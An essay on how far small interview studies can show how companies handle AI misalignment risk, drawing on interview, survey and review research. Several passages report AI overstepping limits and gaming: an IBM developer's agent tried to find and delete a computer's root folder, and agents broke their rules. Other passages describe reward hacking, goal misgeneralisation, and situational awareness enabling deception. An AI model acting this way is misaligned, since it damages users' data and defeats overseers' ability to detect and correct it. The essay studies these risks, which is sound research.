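# What small interview studies can show about how companies handle AI misalignment risk

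## What the interview studies are and what they are asked to show

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. Companies that build or use AI can test for misalignment before they release a system, monitor for it afterwards, or do neither. Outsiders have few ways of finding out which, because some companies publish policies but few let outsiders check what they do. Researchers therefore often interview a handful of engineers and managers at these companies, for about an hour, and report what they say.

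In *AI alignment for ethical compliance and risk mitigation in industrial applications*, a recent study from Lund University in Sweden, Gupta, Song and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven industry professionals about misalignment risks and how firms monitor them. The study covers AI in industrial settings: networks of connected machines and sensors, autonomous systems, and "cyber-physical" systems, in which software controls physical equipment. The researchers found misalignment risks common to these settings and limited use of testing or monitoring dedicated to alignment, with most organisations relying on general oversight instead of specialised tools. They conclude that industrial software engineering needs governance practices tailored to alignment.

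Gupta and colleagues presented the paper on 3 December 2025 in Salerno, at a conference on software process improvement. Five of the seven authors work at Lund University, one at University College London and one at the software company CodeScene. The lead author, Rushali Gupta, is a doctoral student, and Lund lists the dissertation project, begun in March 2024, as "AI Alignment through Continuous Operational Testing". So researchers who found little dedicated testing in industry were also developing a way to do it. This is common in engineering research, where interview studies often identify the problem that a later tool should solve, but it is relevant when reading the conclusion.

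The abstract gives the number of interviews and describes the material that guided them. It omits the number and kind of firms, the interviewees' jobs, how the researchers recruited them, how long the interviews lasted, how the team analysed them, and what limitations the researchers see. Such details normally belong in the body of a paper, and this one runs to 16 pages. But readers who know the finding only from the abstract or a citation have to interpret "most organizations" without them.

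Three taxonomies, or classified lists, guided the conversations. One was the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which range over matters such as privacy, transparency and human oversight. Another summarised known AI risks. The last dealt with "double-edged components", aspects of an AI system that can do good and harm at once. The phrase probably goes back to Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field that lists four of them:

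- situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is and what surroundings it works in;
- broadly scoped goals, which stretch over long periods and open-ended tasks;
- mesa-optimisation objectives, which are aims that a trained model pursues internally and that may differ from the aims its training rewarded;
- access to increased resources, such as websites and the means to act in the world.

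Situational awareness helps a model recognize what people want from it and when to ask for help, but it also makes the model better able to deceive them.

Ji and colleagues define alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and they attribute most failures to two mechanisms. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong aim. Their example is an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway.

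An interview that starts from the EU guidelines and extends to mesa-optimisation covers many topics, and researchers disagree about how many of them the word "misalignment" should cover. In such a study, a "misalignment risk" could be a privacy leak or a model that deceives its supervisors.

### Industrial users and frontier laboratories

The Lund interviews concern companies that put AI into machines and engineering work. These companies are deployers, meaning they use AI in their products or operations, often without having trained it. A reader can learn little from the interviews about frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

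The distinction matters because the two kinds of company can do different things about misalignment. A frontier developer chooses what a model's training rewards and what tests the model must pass before release, and it can retrain a model that misbehaves. A manufacturer that buys access to a model can test it on its own tasks, limit what the model controls, monitor its output and switch it off. It would be alarming if a frontier developer had no dedicated alignment testing. A pump manufacturer with none might only be relying on its supplier, which could be reasonable or careless depending on what the supplier does.

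*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and can revise its judgements. For most risks, the experts held developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Some legislation also singles out these developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California’s SB 53*, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI requires advanced developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents. Someone studying a frontier developer can therefore start with documents that may not exist for a company such as a pump maker.

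A company can both build and use AI. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) treats industrial firms as doing both. Its advice to them includes adding physics-based components to their AI and considering early in research how long industrial machines stay in service. An interviewee "from industry" may have trained the model under discussion, adapted it or bought it, and the Lund abstract does not separate these cases.

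### From recruitment to themes

Researchers conducting an interview study usually choose people for what they are likely to know about the research question, rather than at random. This is called purposive sampling. They often find interviewees through a partner company or their own professional contacts.

An earlier study by some of the same Lund researchers is typical. In *AI Act high-risk requirements readiness*, Wagner, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked how well prepared industry was for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. They worked with one company that makes network video products for security and surveillance. They interviewed six people there, plus three independent experts for a wider view. The interviewees came from middle and upper management.

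Next the researchers write an interview guide, a list of topics and questions. In a semi-structured interview, they work through the list but follow up on anything that seems promising. Wagner and colleagues ran a pilot interview, which lets a team find questions that people misunderstand. Their interviews took about 55 minutes each. They also anonymised their material. Researchers commonly promise this to interviewees who would otherwise hesitate to describe their employer's weaknesses.

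Most teams then transcribe the recordings and code them, which means labelling passages. Suppose an engineer tells the interviewer that nobody tests the firm's model for unintended aims, but that operators watch a dashboard and call the supplier when something looks odd. An analyst might label this passage "no dedicated test", "human watching" and "reliance on supplier". If similar labels appear in other transcripts, the analyst groups them into a theme, perhaps "general oversight in place of specialised tools". Another analyst could count the dashboard as a monitoring practice and give the same passage the opposite label. Wagner and colleagues had several researchers cross-check the work, which gives a team some chance of noticing such disagreements before they affect the findings.

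The researchers found that the company had well-established practices for human oversight, record-keeping and technical documentation. It had more trouble with data quality, with monitoring products after sale, and with the duty to explain individual decisions. They also found that, at the time of the interviews, most of the company's active work on the AI Act took place in its legal department. An engineer who didn't know about that work could have honestly told them that the firm was doing little about the Act. An interviewee's report that something does not happen is therefore reliable only to the extent that the interviewee knows what other departments are doing.

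For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), researchers asked people at several companies whether considering ethics was useful to their organisation. Every respondent agreed that it was, yet the companies had no clear tools or methods for doing so. One respondent thought AI had not reached a level that called for deep ethical consideration. Another, who was developing a medical system, had a more practical view of ethics but said that others outside the company had already dealt with it. The Lund finding six years later was similar, in that people recognised the concern but described no dedicated tool for it. Little may have changed in between, but people in most firms might also give this answer about most abstract risks. More recently, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed half a decade of empirical work on the subject.

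### How a survey differs

In a survey, every respondent gets the same questions and usually chooses among the same answers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used both interviews and a survey on nearly the same subject, so the two methods can be compared directly. Between January and April 2026, the researchers consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals from nine sectors, 31 by video interview and 11 in writing. They asked the professionals whether and how they monitored AI risks and incidents, what they found hardest about staying informed, and what they would need before they could use the classification methods the team had in mind. Afterwards, 44 people filled in a questionnaire with five-point Likert scales, on which a respondent typically marks a level of agreement with a statement.

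The open questions meant the team could learn about a way of monitoring incidents that none of them had thought of. A fixed questionnaire is bad at that, but it lets researchers add up the answers and compare groups, as this team did after sorting respondents by sector (one group, from research and academia, had 14 members).

A total, however, describes only the people who answered. Of the 44 who completed the questionnaire, 29 had already taken part in the consultations, so about two-thirds had already agreed once to discuss AI risk with these researchers. To draw conclusions about firms in general, a survey team has to select its respondents in a known way from a list of those firms, and enough of them have to reply. Many surveys of AI practitioners do not meet that standard, so their percentages seem more precise than they are.

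Researchers often run the two methods in sequence, using interviews to learn what to ask and a survey to count the answers. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) combines interviews with seven practitioners, the same number as in the Lund study, and a survey of 51 people. The researchers stopped interviewing at saturation, when further interviews yield little or nothing new. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), on programmers who build software with models that others trained, combines 16 interviews with a survey of 86 practitioners and an analysis of 874 recorded AI incidents. Gupta and colleagues report only interviews.

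### A ladder of claims

People use interview studies to support claims of very different strength, so it helps to rank them. Claims about the practice of testing a robot's control model for reward hacking before each software update can serve as an example.

1. Existence: some firm, somewhere, runs such a test. One engineer who can describe the test in detail comes close to settling this.
2. Reasons: why people adopt the test or avoid it. The engineer may explain that a customer demanded it, or that a manager dropped it because it delayed every update by two days. People can be wrong about their own motives, but it is hard to see how a researcher would learn of the two days without asking.
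3. Frequency: how common the test is. This takes a count over a defined population of firms, including the ones that would not talk.
4. Conduct: whether a particular, named firm really runs the test. This takes logs, documents or access to the firm. Interviewers who promise anonymity have given up the possibility of publishing such a claim, whatever they heard.
5. Effect: whether the test reduces risk. This takes some comparison of what happens with the test and without it. A firm can run a test faithfully for years and catch nothing, because the test is poor or because there was nothing to catch.

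The order is rough, because an inspector can establish what one named firm does without knowing how common it is. But the claims need different evidence, and a writer can slip from "some firms" to "firms" to "most firms" without noticing.

Small studies are often most useful for explaining why something happens. Wagner, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AI Act high-risk AI compliance challenge and industry impact*, drew on 16 respondents, from six companies and a group of three independent experts. They identified four factors that affect how hard companies find the Act's high-risk rules: industry and brand values, the regulation a firm is already subject to, its experience with AI, and its size. A reader can check whether the same factors matter at another company, but the list does not show how many European firms are struggling with the rules.

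The sentences of the Lund abstract fall on different rungs, and some fall on none.

| Statement in the abstract | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Industry embeds AI more and more in its products and engineering | Frequency, as background and not as a finding from the interviews |
| Alignment with safety, reliability and ethical standards is essential | Value judgement, off the ladder |
| Practical methods for managing misalignment risk remain underdeveloped | Existence and effect, again as background |
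| The aim is to explore awareness of the risks and current monitoring | Existence (awareness of a risk is not yet a practice) |
| Seven interviews examined perceptions, practices and approaches | Method, suited to existence and reasons |
| Three taxonomies guided the discussions | Method, no claim on the ladder |
| The analysis found common risks, and limited use of dedicated testing or monitoring | Existence, shading into frequency |
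| Most organisations rely on general oversight, not specialised tools | Frequency |
| The findings point to a need for tailored governance practices | Effect, with a value judgement |

No statement concerns the conduct of a named firm. The results and the conclusion need the most care. "Common" risks may mean risks that several interviewees shared or risks that are widespread in industry, and seven interviews can show only the first. "Limited use" of dedicated testing means that such testing was nearly absent, but this finding depends heavily on what counts as "dedicated". *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* observes that many research and development activities address ethical AI without going by that name. The same may be true of alignment, since a team that checks a controller for unintended behaviour as part of validation or functional safety could truthfully say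 that it has no alignment tests.

"Most organizations" is a claim about frequency. If each of the seven interviewees spoke for one employer, the claim rests on at most seven organisations, and four would be enough for "most". The phrase is acceptable as a summary of the interviews, but they are very weak evidence about industry as a whole. Even if the seven had been drawn at random from all industrial firms, which nothing in the abstract suggests, a result of four in seven would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share anywhere between about 18% and 90%.

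The conclusion that industry needs tailored practices is an even stronger claim, because it assumes that general oversight misses problems which tailored practices would catch. An interviewee might describe a case where this happened, which would be valuable, but seven interviews do not compare firms that have tailored practices with firms that lack them. The recommendation may well be right for other reasons. For instance, Ji and colleagues describe how deceptive behaviour in a model can make misalignment much harder to detect, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary supervision will be enough.

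There are three main views on how strong a claim interviews can support. One is that a few good interviews are enough if the question is what exists and why, and the interviewees are in a position to know. A more sceptical view is that what people say is poor evidence of what they do, so even a modest claim about practice is in doubt until somebody has watched the work. A third is that written records are a better guide, because a researcher can collect them for every firm on a list and anyone can check them afterwards.

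## The view that a few good interviews are enough for the right question

The simplest argument for small studies is that one credible account can refute a claim about every company. For example, an account from one company that tests its robots for reward hacking would refute the claim that no company does. The account has to come from someone who was in a position to see the test, and it has to be specific enough to be hard to make up.

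Small interview studies are much better at showing that a practice exists than that it is missing. If seven engineers have never heard of a particular test, an eighth might still run it. This is a problem for the Lund study, whose main finding is a scarcity.

Defenders of small studies think interviews can explain why people act as they do, as well as provide counterexamples. They think critics who object to the number of interviewees are mistakenly judging interviews by the standards of surveys.

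### Cases instead of samples

The sociologist Mario Small (2009) made this argument in *How many cases do I need?* to colleagues who study urban poverty and immigration. Because demographers and economists often review their work, many of these colleagues had borrowed statistical language, for instance by picking a few dozen interviewees "at random" and calling them "representative". Small thinks this fails even by statistical standards, and he uses an invented student called Jane to explain why.

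Jane wants to know what working-class African Americans think about immigration. She picks 100 names from one city's telephone directory. Sixty people hang up, and 35 eventually sit down with her for two hours. She has interviewed the people who were friendly enough to confide in a stranger, and she knows nothing about the others. She also has too few of them. Suppose she only wanted to estimate how many people in a large population would answer yes to a single question, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence. She would need

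n = z² × p(1 − p) / c² = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

people, where z is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence, p is the expected share of yes answers (0.5 is the most demanding assumption) and c is the margin of error. Even for a population of 1,000 she would need 278. Run backwards, the formula gives 35 perfectly random interviewees a margin of about 17 points either way.

Longer interviews don't make a small sample representative. Small imagines a researcher asking a statistically average American, a married woman of 36 with a high-school education, whether Turkey should join the European Union. Talking to her for another 200 hours would not make her opinion the average American's.

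His advice to Jane is to stop treating her interviewees as a sample and to treat each one as a case, much as a scientist treats each experiment in a series. He adapts this distinction from Robert Yin, who writes about case studies. In a study of AI testing, the procedure might go like this:

1. The researcher interviews an engineer whose firm dropped a test for reward hacking because it delayed every update by two days.
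2. The researcher forms a hypothesis, that firms drop tests which hold up releases.
3. The researcher looks for another firm with a slow test, to see whether the same thing happened there. Small calls this literal replication.
4. The researcher looks for a firm whose test runs overnight and delays nothing. If the hypothesis is right, this firm should have kept its test. Small calls this theoretical replication, because the theory predicts a different result.
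5. After each interview the researcher revises the hypothesis and the questions, and stops at saturation.

Perhaps the second firm kept its slow test because a customer insisted on it. The hypothesis then becomes that when a test delays releases, whether the firm keeps it depends on whether a customer is asking for it. This has the form Small recommends, "when X occurs, whether Y follows depends on W". He contrasts it with "all entities of type A have characteristic Z", as in "industrial firms don't test for misalignment". A researcher who has seen how delay and customer pressure affect the decision at a few firms has some reason to expect the same at others, while one who has only seen no tests at a few firms can only hope that the rest are similar. The anthropologist Clyde Mitchell, on whom Small draws, called the first kind of reasoning logical inference and the second statistical inference.

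The procedure breaks most of the rules of survey research. The researcher chooses people deliberately, asks them different questions and can't say in advance how many there will be. As a result, the researcher can't report percentages. Small says explicitly that Jane could not report that 25% of working-class African Americans favour immigration reform, however well she chose her cases. He would presumably object to a claim about "most organizations" in industry as firmly as a statistician would.

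Small does claim too much when he writes that readers could be as confident in Jane's findings as in a long series of psychology experiments, his model for how cases build on each other. In an experiment, the researcher changes one thing and measures what people then do. In an interview, an engineer who says the manager dropped the test because of the two-day delay is offering a theory about the firm, and the manager may have had another reason. Interviews at more firms help only if engineers at different firms don't share the same mistaken theory.

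### Information power

*Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (Malterud, Siersma and Guassora, 2016) proposed using "information power" to think about how many people to interview. The more relevant information the participants hold, the fewer of them a study needs. The idea has been influential, with 8,394 citations listed on the University of Copenhagen's page for the paper. The paper names five factors, and later studies that apply them explain how each one affects the number of participants needed.

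| Factor | Fewer people are enough when | More people are needed when |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the study | the question is narrow | the question is broad |
| Specificity of the sample | participants know the exact subject at first hand | their knowledge and experience vary widely |
| Established theory | existing theory guides the questions | there is little theory to build on |
| Quality of dialogue | the interviewer is skilled and the answers are rich | the interviewer seldom challenges an answer |
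| Analysis | the team studies one case in depth | the team compares many cases |

The factors can call for different sample sizes. *Identifying relevant factors for successful implementation into routine practice*, a study of self-care for heart failure, had a broad aim and an inexperienced interviewer, which called for more people, but it also had expert interviewees and established theories to work from, which called for fewer. The researchers gave the most weight to the interviewees' expertise. *Healthy Trust and Pandemic Readiness in the Context of Messenger RNA Vaccines* had a broad aim and participants with very different experiences, and it aimed for 150 to 170 people. By contrast, *Determinants of readiness to implement forensic patient-oriented research* covered one kind of research at one high-secure hospital, and its team considered 35 people enough.

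The five factors don't produce a number, and researchers mostly judge for themselves whether their sample is large enough. *Shining a light on chronic pain*, a study of pain at work, invited 30 people, recruited 15 and judged by the five factors that 15 were sufficient. They may well have been, but the team had already approached everyone who was eligible, so it would have had 15 whatever the factors implied. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Perceived Effectiveness of Video-Based Patient Records* also points out that researchers can't judge the quality of the dialogue until the interviews are under way, so a team can't settle how many interviews are enough when it plans the study.

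Even so, the model is useful to readers, who can apply it themselves. A few interviews may explain much of why teams abandon a particular kind of test, if the researcher talks to engineers who have run it. The same number of interviews gives only weak evidence of how aware industry is of misalignment in every sense of the word.

### Thirty-five developers at IBM

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) comes close to what the defenders have in mind. The researchers interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who all built AI agents and had tried to deal with the risks of their own product. An AI agent is a product in which a language model or similar system uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with some independence. The study's framework, taken from earlier work on why people neglect computer security, distinguishes awareness of a danger,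 motivation to act on it, and ability to do so.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They described their product, chose the three principles out of eight (such as privacy, reliability and accountability) that worried them most, and then rated how relevant various risks under those principles were to the product. The interviewer could then ask about a particular agent instead of AI in general.

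The interviews lasted about an hour and had three main parts. In the first, the interviewer asked when the team had last discussed a risk related to each chosen principle. That question is harder to answer with a platitude than one about whether the team takes privacy seriously. In the second, the researchers randomly drew five risks from those the developer had rated relevant, and the developer ranked them and explained the top and bottom choices.

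For the last part, the developer filled in a cause-and-control diagram known as a bow-tie. The risk goes in the middle, for example that an agent deletes files it should have left alone. The left side lists possible causes, such as a vague tool description, along with any control that prevents each one, such as narrower permissions. The right side lists the consequences, such as lost customer data, and the controls that would limit the damage, such as a way to undo the agent's actions. For each control, the interviewer asked what difficulties the team had met and what it had to give up. A developer whose team had done little would have had trouble filling in the diagram.

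The interviews turned up cases of agents doing things nobody intended. IBM's cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, the top-level directory of a computer's file system. Eight of the 35 developers raised the concern that agents break the rules set for them. This is enough to prove that such problems occur in commercial development.

The study is more interesting for the reasons developers gave. They prioritized risks that threatened the product, for example by making the agent unreliable, driving away users or breaking a regulation. They paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. Twenty-two said controls added to engineering costs, and 15 described risks they did not consider theirs to fix, often because another team had built the component. Twelve said safeguards made the agent perform worse or do less.

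That last complaint is related to the main finding, that developers often made agents safer by limiting their autonomy. They required a person to approve actions, cut down the list of tools or fixed the steps in advance. One developer had replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Others added a second model to check the first, but 17 developers worried that controls like these were inconsistent, since many of these controls also relied on language models.

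Much of this would be hard to find in a document. Two developers described things that few companies would publish. One team's control was a disclaimer telling users that the agent might go wrong. In a register of risks and controls it would look like any other entry, but the developer called it "a crappy solution" and said it amounted to giving up. The other developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners did not consider a priority, so the developer's team had to work around it.

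AI safety and ethics researchers also value this kind of evidence, at least in principle. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 of them and interviewed 17, mainly about research on how AI affects people. They found that the researchers valued qualitative methods for explaining how harms come about but made little use of them. Those with a technical background tended to value research on people less.

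The numbers in the IBM study need careful interpretation because Lee and colleagues counted how many developers raised a theme. Each conversation was built around the developer's own product, so not raising a theme is weak evidence that a developer was unconcerned about it. The 27 developers who didn't bring up rule-breaking agents might have agreed at once if the interviewer had mentioned them. Developers could also choose only three principles, so someone who ranked job losses fourth among their worries might not have raised them.

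The company setting also limited the study. An internal committee approved it on condition that the researchers did not collect age, gender or identifying information, so nobody can check whether answers differed by age or gender. The lead author conducted the interviews while working at IBM Research, and the three people who coded the transcripts were also IBM employees. To guard against bias, they developed the codes and themes with authors from outside the company. The developers had all worked on risks before, so they were probably more alert to them than most developers. IBM also had an AI ethics board and software for governing AI, and a start-up with neither may face different obstacles.

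These are real drawbacks, though an outsider probably could not have recruited people from so many product teams at one company. The study also offers a hypothesis of the kind Small wants, namely that whether developers act on a risk they know about depends on whether it threatens the product's success. Researchers can test this at a firm unlike IBM.

### What 161 studies add up to

Defenders can also answer that nobody has to rely on one study. For *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, published in August 2026, the reviewers read 161 studies of how practitioners handle matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Interviews were the main method by far. The reviewers count 106 studies that used them, against 28 with surveys, 26 with workshops and only three with contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks about what they are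 doing. (Some studies used more than one method.)

More than 120 of the papers, from the earliest to the latest, mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. One team might have happened to interview an unusually neglected group of engineers, but it is very unlikely that so many teams did. Repetition can't remove an error the studies have in common, though. People who care about responsible AI are more likely to agree to an interview about it, and also more likely to feel that it deserves a bigger budget. The studies also cover few regions, with only nine including participants from Asia and the great majority of the rest drawing on the United States and Europe. The size of that majority is unclear because the review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one passage and 38% in another.

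There is a more serious problem with the figures for the size of the interview studies. The review gives a mean of 27 participants, a standard deviation of 25.79 and a range of 12 to 55. These can't all be right. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean, and for values between 12 and 55 with a mean of 27 it is largest when every study has either exactly 12 participants or exactly 55. It then comes to

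√((27 − 12) × (55 − 27)) = √420 ≈ 20.5,

well short of 25.79. Possibly the range leaves out a few very large studies, but a reader has no way of knowing which figure is wrong, and should not use any of them as a benchmark for how many interviews are normal.

The review's most striking finding is that work on responsible AI has become more formal. In studies from before about 2022, it was mostly improvised and depended on individual enthusiasts. In fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others, practitioners described finding biases by chance or raising them in casual conversation. Since 2023, interviewees have more often described set procedures, specialised job titles and, in some companies, documentation work that counts towards their performance targets. The reviewers consider the shift real but incomplete.

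Practice may have changed, but researchers also interviewed different people and asked different questions. Some of the recent evidence comes from fairness specialists, who will naturally talk about fairness procedures. In earlier studies, researchers often asked for feedback on their own tools, so it makes sense that many participants had never used them. The reviewers also found consistently higher awareness among European practitioners, who often credited EU regulation, so a growing share of Europeans among interviewees would make awareness seem to rise even if nobody had learned anything.

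Expectations also changed. By 2023 many companies had published principles and told their staff that responsible AI was important. An engineer who was openly indifferent to the subject in 2019 might have known not to show it a few years later, whether or not the work had changed.

The best evidence in the review is a study by Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. The practitioners saw a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important. A change in recruitment can't explain this result, because the same people were interviewed both times. But they could have learned the expected answer between interviews, and thinking an issue is important doesn't mean acting on it. A 2024 survey comparison, which found more concern about fairness than a 2019 survey had, is weaker evidence because the two surveys differed in design and in how they recruited respondents.

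The job titles are harder to explain away, because researchers can interview specialists in responsible AI only if companies employ them. An employee is also unlikely to imagine a performance target. So formal roles and procedures probably did become more common, at least among the mostly Western companies that these studies cover, though the studies don't show by how much. The reviewers warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing what it builds, and they suspect that this may already be happening.

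All this also bears only indirectly on misalignment. Most of the 161 studies deal with older, predictive systems rather than generative AI, and the reviewers list frontier developers among the places researchers still need to study.

### How far up the ladder this goes

The defenders' case is strongest for the most basic claim, that a practice exists. It is nearly as strong for claims about the reasons behind a practice, as long as researchers test each interviewee's explanation at the next firm. A single small study provides almost no evidence of how common a practice is. Many such studies together can support a claim about a trend, such as "formal roles are more common than in 2019", but a claim like "most companies have formal roles" still requires a count.

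Readers mostly can't learn about a company's conduct from these interviews, even in the unusual case where they know its name. Lee and colleagues promised to de-identify their recordings, so a reader can learn that some IBM teams require human approval and that one relied on a disclaimer, but not which products were involved.

Interviews can't show effect, the top rung, if the people interviewed don't know the answer themselves. Ten of the IBM developers had trouble assessing the risks of their own agents. One, whose agent did legal and compliance work, said there was almost no way to tell whether its output was correct.

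## The view that what people say is poor evidence of what they do

Defenders of small studies argue that the interviewees were in a position to know. Sceptics reply that people often misdescribe their own conduct without meaning to deceive, because an interview is a different situation from work and people remember their working days imperfectly. An engineer may sincerely say that the team investigates every alert, but the interviewer learns for certain only that the engineer believes this.

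The sociologists Jerolmack and Khan (2014) make the best-known recent version of this argument in *Talk Is Cheap*. They use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring how people behave in a situation from what they say about it. This includes inferring conduct from opinions ("safety comes first here") and from self-reports ("we test every release"). They think interviewers and survey researchers routinely make both inferences and seldom check either.

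### Hotels, employers and mothers

Their oldest evidence comes from the 1930s, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. The three of them called at 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later asked the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all of the answers were no. (Scholars disagree about how he asked. Jerolmack and Khan have him telephoning, while Bernard, Killworth and colleagues (1984), in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, have him sending letters.)

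LaPiere's study is less conclusive than its fame suggests. The person who answered his question may not have been the clerk at the front desk. The question was also about Chinese people in general, whereas the clerk saw two particular travellers with an American companion. Still, the first problem is common in research on companies, where a manager often answers questions about what an engineer does.

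A more recent study, by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, compared what employers said about hiring black men with criminal records to how they responded when such men applied for jobs. According to Jerolmack and Khan, the survey answers implied that employers would call back 61.7% of these applicants, but they called back only 14.7%. Part of the gap may exist because employers who were sincerely willing to hire these men preferred other applicants, but 47 percentage points is a lot to explain that way.

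The hotel owners behaved better than they said they would and the employers behaved worse, so a reader can't correct for the problem by assuming that everyone exaggerates their virtues.

Jerolmack and Khan explain the gap between what people say and what they do by arguing that attitudes depend on the situation as much as on the person. They borrow a 1950s example of a woman who told an interviewer that she believed in careful budgeting, then bought a dress she hadn't budgeted for while shopping with a friend she felt competitive with. On their view, it makes no sense to ask which was her real attitude. An engineer could likewise believe, in an interview, that a model that fails a safety test should not be released. With a customer waiting, the same engineer might agree with colleagues that the test is probably at fault.

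People also leave out what they take for granted. When the sociologist Annette Lareau interviewed working-class and middle-class mothers, they expressed similar beliefs about raising children. When she watched the families, she found that middle-class parents filled their children's days with organised activities and negotiated with them, while working-class parents set firm rules but left their children more free time. The parents could not easily have described these habits to an interviewer, because to them this was just how people raise children. Similarly, a software team that reruns a failed test until it passes might not think to mention it.

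Jerolmack and Khan do allow exceptions. They note that attitudes predict voting well, with correlations as high as 0.85, and they accept accounts as evidence of conduct wherever somebody has shown that such accounts predict it. They also accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events and practices that a researcher cannot observe. This is a big concession for research on AI companies, where outsiders can observe very little. But they still demand that researchers who have only interviews write "engineers say that they test", not "engineers test".

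### The reply from interviewers

Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler, whose work Jerolmack and Khan had criticised, replied the same year in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (2014). They argued that it is too narrow to ask whether attitudes match behaviour. They use interviews to learn how people classify the world, whom they look up to and what arguments they have available. Swidler gave her interviewees imaginary cases, asked for examples when they generalised, and challenged their reasoning harder than textbooks advise. She was more interested in the range of things they could think than in which opinion was truly theirs.

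In a study of AI companies, this approach could show what engineers count as misalignment, who they think should deal with it, and which excuses for skipping a test their colleagues would accept.

Lamont and Swidler also point out that observers miss a lot. Two people in the same room may act differently because one has a family to fall back on and the other has a prison record, and an observer can see neither. Someone who watched an engineer close an alert without reading it would have to ask to learn that the last forty had been false alarms, or that a manager had complained a month earlier about time wasted on them.

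They also acknowledge the weaknesses of interviews. When people tell their own story, they make events more coherent than they were, and the outcome seems inevitable. The engineer's story of the test dropped over a two-day delay is suspiciously tidy in this way, and may leave out months of muddle beforehand.

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Lamont and Swidler grant that direct observation can be more accurate on basic facts and is better for studying how people interact in natural settings, and Jerolmack and Khan grant that interviews show how people see their world. Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan*, wanted to moderate the critique. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, notes the reply that talk is itself a kind of action.

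But Lamont and Swidler mostly defend interviews by recommending different questions, which doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether firms test their models. In the Lund study, Gupta and colleagues asked about both perceptions and practices. The sceptics' objection applies in full to the study's finding that firms make little use of dedicated tests, but hardly at all to its findings about perceptions.

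The sceptics' case also has a gap, because LaPiere's hoteliers and Pager and Quillian's employers were saying what they would do, while an engineer who describes yesterday's work is recalling it. Judging the engineer's kind of account requires studies that compare recollections with records.

### Honest recollections set against records

Bernard and colleagues collected such studies in 1984, along with seven experiments that three of them had run. In one, 25 deaf people in the Washington area who communicated by teletype ranked the others by how often they were in touch, then logged their messages for three weeks. The person each participant contacted most was among the four they had ranked highest only 52% of the time. The researchers ran similar tests with amateur radio operators, a university department, an office, a student fraternity and the users of an early electronic mail network,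 where the computer recorded who wrote to whom.

Across the experiments, people could recall or predict less than half of their communications. Those who normally kept records, such as the radio operators, were no more accurate than the rest. Age, sex and time spent in the group did not explain who was more accurate either.

The other studies they reviewed covered all sorts of behaviour:

| What people reported | What researchers checked it against | Result |
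|---|---|---|
| Sick leave over four and a half months | Leave records of 433 British government employees | 192 of the 205 who had taken none were right, but only 74 of the 228 who had taken some |
| Hospital stays of one day | Objective records | People left out 26% of them |
| Signing a petition just over a year earlier | The petition | 56% of the signers said they had signed |
| Phone calls, in a two-week diary | Monitoring at the telephone exchange | 71% of diarists fell in the right band (1–5 calls, 6–10 and so on) |

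Bernard and colleagues concluded that, on average, about half of what people report is probably wrong in some way. This figure is very rough because it averages over behaviours that have little in common and counts small mistakes along with large ones. Much of the behaviour was also trivial, such as chatting to someone at the office, which few people try to remember. An engineer will probably remember the night a robot drove into a wall. However, people also left out about a quarter of their days in hospital, which are not trivial events.

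The sick-leave figures are especially relevant to a study that reports finding little of something. People who had taken no leave nearly always reported this correctly, but 154 of those who had taken some got it wrong. If all 154 had answered "none", only 55% of the "none" answers (192 out of 346) would have been correct. Some of them presumably gave the wrong number of days instead, so the true figure would be higher. Still, an honest "we've had no incidents" might come from a firm that had none or from a person who has forgotten them.

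People also fill gaps in their memory with what normally happens. In one experiment, researchers stopped customers leaving restaurants and asked what the waiters had been wearing. None of the restaurants had any waiters, yet the customers agreed with each other more about the waiters' clothes than about the waitresses'. They also described the music in more detail in restaurants that had played none. In an unpublished experiment, people who had recently attended a talk were asked the colour of the chalkboard. It was blue, but most said green, the colour of every other chalkboard on campus. When the experimenter pressed them, those who had said blue kept their answer, and most of those who had said green soon abandoned theirs.

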